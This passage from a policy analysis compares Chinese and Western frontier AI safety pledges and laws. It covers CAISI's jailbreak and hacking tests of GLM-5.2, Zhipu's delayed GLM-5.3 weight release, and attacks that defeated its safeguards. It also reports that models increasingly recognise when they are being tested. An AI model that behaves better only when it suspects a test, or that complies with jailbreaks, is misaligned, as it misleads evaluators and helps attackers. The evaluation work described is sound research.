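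Officials would probably have turned their attention to AI agents even if nobody had signed a pledge. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, and several agencies issued warnings about it. This is a simpler explanation for the sequence of events than the idea that the pledge served as a draft rule, although the sequence fits both.

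Companies have also kept signing pledges since the officials got involved. In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 other companies signed a pact on how agents handle personal data (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In November, CAICT led 20 organisations in launching a broader convention. It looks as much like industrial policy as safety policy, because its eight measures, listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), include compatible systems and faster use of agents in factories as well as better defences against attacks.

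Even if the draft-rule theory is right, it supports convergence better than redundancy, because it means that a pledge is ahead of the law today and will become redundant later. American companies openly accepted the same thing in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), where they said their promises would last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

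### Could the security assessment cover frontier risks?

The quickest way to turn the Seoul promises into Chinese law would be to add them to the security assessment, as Zhang and colleagues propose. A company filing a model would have to submit a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and the precautions the company would take at each. It would also have to test for catastrophic risks, perhaps using the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, and report the results.

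They base their case on the powers regulators already have. The CAC can keep a service off the market, and companies already prepare documents and run numerical tests to satisfy it. They also see a precedent in TC260's 2024 requirements, which include a passage on long-term risks.

Asia Society is more doubtful. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the Chinese bodies that know how to test frontier models have little power, and the powerful ones lack the specialists. It sees no Chinese institution with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. The United States has a similar gap, since its main centre for testing AI models cannot stop a release. But the American nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since April 2024, and Chinese testing bodies do not appear to have comparable arrangements.

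The gap matters because frontier tests are harder to grade than content tests. An ordinary reviewer can tell whether an answer is insulting, but it takes a biologist to judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and the correct answers are dangerous to share.

China's own testing programmes have made some progress, but much work remains. A CAICT report from November 2025, cited by Zhang and colleagues, assessed 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often amateurs could get complete attack code from them. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. AI Safety in China reported that it was unclear when the rest would follow. *China works on AI safety benchmark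 as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a separate state-led benchmark aimed at familiar problems such as data leaks and invented facts.

In March 2026 TC260 took a step towards closing the gap by setting up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. His deputies include people from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. Some of the country's leading testers now have a direct role in writing the standards, although they still do not decide which models may launch.

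Lack of expertise seems a good reason to start small, but not to put off starting. The CAC already relies on companies to assess themselves, and an official without training in biology can still see when a company has no thresholds. Cyber tests could come next, since CAICT has experience with them. Biological tests would probably have to wait for specialists with secure facilities.

This would still not meet the third condition of the redundancy rule, because a test at filing would come after development and would miss models that a company released only as open weights abroad.

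### Are Western commitments still voluntary?

It is now out of date to describe China as having binding rules and the West as having promises, though the table could be read that way. The description was fair when the Seoul Commitments appeared.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what the developer will do if a model crosses a threshold. The developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties go up to $1 million, according to Zhang and colleagues. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

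The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, works less directly. Signing it is voluntary, but providers of the most capable models must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, either by using the code or in some other way. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies have to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached.

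Under the redundancy rule, the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is now largely redundant for a large developer covered by SB 53, but not for Zhipu under Chinese law. The promise to stop development is a different case because SB 53 leaves the choice of thresholds and precautions largely to the developer, though a developer that wrote a halt into its framework would have to honour it.

American federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, signed a White House agreement on frontier models. They promised internal controls, independent outside reviews and oversight by a board committee, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it contains no penalties, as CNR reported.

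Both sides therefore mix law and promises, and the larger difference is in what the law covers. A Chinese chatbot must pass tests on political content before launch, while SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks. Enforcement also differs. The CAC can refuse to let a service launch, whereas California mainly requires developers to publish their plans and punishes them for not following them. If Chinese regulators extended the security assessment to frontier risks, they would have more power over dangerous models than California has.

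## Checking what companies have done beyond the law

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether Zhipu or Alibaba keeps its safety promises, but they can read what each company publishes, test its models and follow how it releases them. These checks sometimes expose a broken promise but rarely prove that a company has kept one.

### What companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. Only nine of the models, or 1.1%, had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

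The other totals do not quite add up, though the gaps do not change the main finding much. SemiAnalysis matched a published result to a specific model in 31 cases and found no safety disclosure in 813, which leaves 13 releases. Those 13 probably had some disclosure that was too general to match to one version. A Russian summary of the original post, Antipov (2026), *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, adds that 16 models had results published after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Together with the nine published at launch, that accounts for 25 of the 31. The other six are unexplained, perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date them.

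The content of those few documents matters more for the Seoul Commitments. SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful answers, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, so a company could be counted without having looked at frontier risk. According to Antipov, only three documents covered cyber or biological capabilities.

Companies may still have tested the 813 models. The security assessment requires them to test public chatbots before launch, and the results go to officials. They may also have tested for hacking or weapons risks and kept the results private. A company that publishes no test results for one model doesn't automatically break a pledge, because neither the Seoul nor the AIIA text requires published results for every release.

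The count also includes no Western companies, so it is not evidence that they do better. It goes back to years before either pledge existed, but the age of the models does not explain the low figure. Among reasoning models, which Chinese companies have released only since late 2024, 93% had no published results.

### The Seoul signatories

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI can be checked more directly, because the Seoul Commitments require each of them to publish a safety framework. In 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

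It is unclear whether any of the three has published a framework since. A framework would name severe risks, set a threshold for each and explain what the company will do if a model reaches it, so a page of hacking scores would not be enough. Anyone who wants to repeat the charge would first need to check for such a document.

A framework written by someone else would not be enough either. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models that used software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither organisation signed the Seoul Commitments, so their framework did not fulfil Zhipu's promise. But it gave Chinese companies a local example to copy, so it is harder to excuse those that have no framework of their own.

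Companies' disclosures through CAICT under the AIIA Commitments can support a claim that a company has a safety team or red-teams its models, both of which are part of the domestic pledge. But a company could report all of that without ever setting a threshold, so it could make a good AIIA disclosure and still break its Seoul promise.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful public test of whether a Chinese model refuses dangerous requests. CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models. Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026 and reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities or safeguards.

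CAISI's testers wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They gave GLM-5.2 each request directly, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. It refused most of the requests both ways. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker might have gained little even when a jailbreak worked.

GLM-5.2 complied much more often when the task did not sound malicious. CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks, and it never refused. The sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all ten. But GLM-5.2's safeguards clearly do not reliably stop this kind of work.

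It is less clear whether they should, because security researchers also build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American models hindered the work. A test that rewards only refusals would count GLM-5.2's help as a failure.

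GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed recipe that would never work counted against a model as much as one that would.

These results suggest that the law and the pledges cover different risks. Zhipu has to pass the content tests to offer a public chatbot in China, yet it released a model that would help with attack code and many sensitive biological questions.

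CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers, but it tested the American models through their makers' services, with filters on. Zhipu's own service, which the CAC assesses, also has filters, and these might have stopped some of the requests. CAISI warns that tests of that service could turn out differently.

The comparison is therefore an unfair way to judge Zhipu's Chinese chatbot, but a reasonable way to judge the danger from an attacker, who can download GLM-5.2 and run it without the filters. It may even understate that danger, since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals trained into the model.

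A missing refusal matters more when the model is more capable. On ExploitBench, the set of V8 tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for its Claude Mythos Preview. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. The gap was six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so weak safeguards are becoming more dangerous.

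### Do signatories' models behave better?

An older test allows a rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul Commitments or the original AIIA text and one that did not. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, measured how often models gave safe answers and how well they resisted jailbreaks. The scores below are from TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*.

| Model | Developer | Pledges signed | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
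|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | Seoul | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | Seoul and AIIA | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Seoul | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | AIIA | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | Alibaba | AIIA | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Neither | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | AIIA | 87% | 32% |

The three Seoul signatories are at the top, but the gap between Alibaba's two models weakens the case that the pledge helped. One resisted 84% of jailbreaks and the other 32%, although both came from the same signatory under the same regulator. Moonshot's model falls between them. With only seven models, the differences could easily come from how each company trained a particular model.

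So signing the voluntary commitments is a poor substitute for testing a company's model. MiniMax's result also makes it hard to argue that Chinese models are generally easier to jailbreak. But Holistic AI tested for harmful answers in general, so its scores provide little information about frontier risks.

China has its own testers, including CAICT. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found in 2025 that CAICT's safety benchmark was the only one of three leading Chinese benchmarks to get regular updates. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images or other media. It used attacks such as prompt injection, in which text planted in a model's input overrides its instructions. These tests are useful for security, but they do not measure whether a model can help with a weapon. CAICT also leads the AIIA, so it is evaluating members of its own alliance.

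All of these tests are becoming harder to interpret. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described a scenario as probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its refusal score will overstate how often it refuses in normal use.

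A CAC filing does not solve this problem, because it provides no evidence about frontier risks and does not even guarantee that a company still meets the rules on data. In December 2026, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau said it had found problems with training data at more than 60% of the AI companies it inspected that year (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). The inspections covered registered models and services. The bureau did not disclose how many companies it had inspected, and the police may have picked ones they already suspected, so the rate for all registered companies could be much lower.

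### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best example of a Chinese company taking a precaution the law did not require. When it announced the model, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, as Axios reported.

The reason was the model's skill at hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks.

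Zhipu calls this capability "emergent", which somewhat overstates how unplanned it was, because the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Zhipu must have expected the model to get better at this, though it may have been surprised by how quickly it did.

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The Interim Measures do not cover the release of weights, and the draft export controls on hacking technology came two months later.

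The delay fits the AIIA Commitments well, since they call for red-teaming models before release and taking appropriate safety measures with open-source models. It only partly fits the Seoul Commitments, under which release should depend on whether the risk is below a threshold. Zhipu looked for a dangerous capability and acted on what it found, but it announced from the start that the weights would follow in two weeks, and its plan, as reported, included no such threshold.

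It is also unclear how much the pledges influenced Zhipu, which had commercial reasons to look responsible. It used the launch to promote GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, with a new programme to scan open-source software for bugs.

Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring presumably run on Zhipu's servers, so they don't affect people who download the weights. Only the training stays with the weights, and users can undo it, as with GLM-5.2. Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model after release.

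Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, simulated attacks on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Even simple methods defeated its safeguards in at least 64% of attempts, and in some tests every time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so their verdict that Zhipu released the model "without meaningful safeguards" deserves some caution. CAISI's separate assessment in September rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. This confirms part of their account, but a finding about capability does not settle how good the safeguards were.

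The delay probably helped defenders a little, because Zhipu's partners got the model two weeks before everyone else. But it could not make the weights safe to publish if they were dangerous.

### Moonshot, and safety as compliance

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Unlike a filter, this change remains when someone downloads the model, although the user can train the knowledge back in.

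The benefit was modest. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot's models were already a concern because CAISI had given Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2's score. But Moonshot did give up some performance for safety, and it had signed neither the Seoul Commitments nor the original AIIA text, so judging Chinese companies by their signatures would have missed this.

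After the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin reported that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. This would explain the SemiAnalysis count, because a company that tests mainly to satisfy a regulator has little reason to publish the results. It fits less well with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developers took precautions that no regulator is known to have requested.

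Attitudes may be changing as the models improve. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that Chinese AI companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. Until recently, few of them had a model whose hacking skills were strong enough to justify holding it back. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and both concern cyber risks, which developers can measure more easily than biological risks or loss of control.

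### The same checks applied to Anthropic

Anthropic signed the Seoul Commitments and has published a safety framework, so it passes the first check. But California's SB 53 now requires such a framework, so having one no longer shows that a company is going beyond the law. Companies can also weaken their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, so it helps to check that a promise is still in the current version before giving a company credit for it.

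The model tests are favourable to Anthropic, but its own researchers ran the one in which simple attacks failed against Claude. CAISI's results are more independent, and the American models in its biology test answered far fewer sensitive questions than GLM-5.2. But CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, so the results do not show how Claude would behave if someone stole its weights.

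The closest parallel to Zhipu's delay is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 to trusted defenders only. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, while Zhipu's restrictions were temporary. Anthropic can keep its restrictions in place because it does not release its models' weights, whereas Zhipu could no longer restrict access once it had published its model's weights.

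Even so, Anthropic's caution with Mythos Preview does not prove that the Seoul Commitments worked. To prove that, one would have to show that the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's framework and that a rule then required the company to restrict it.
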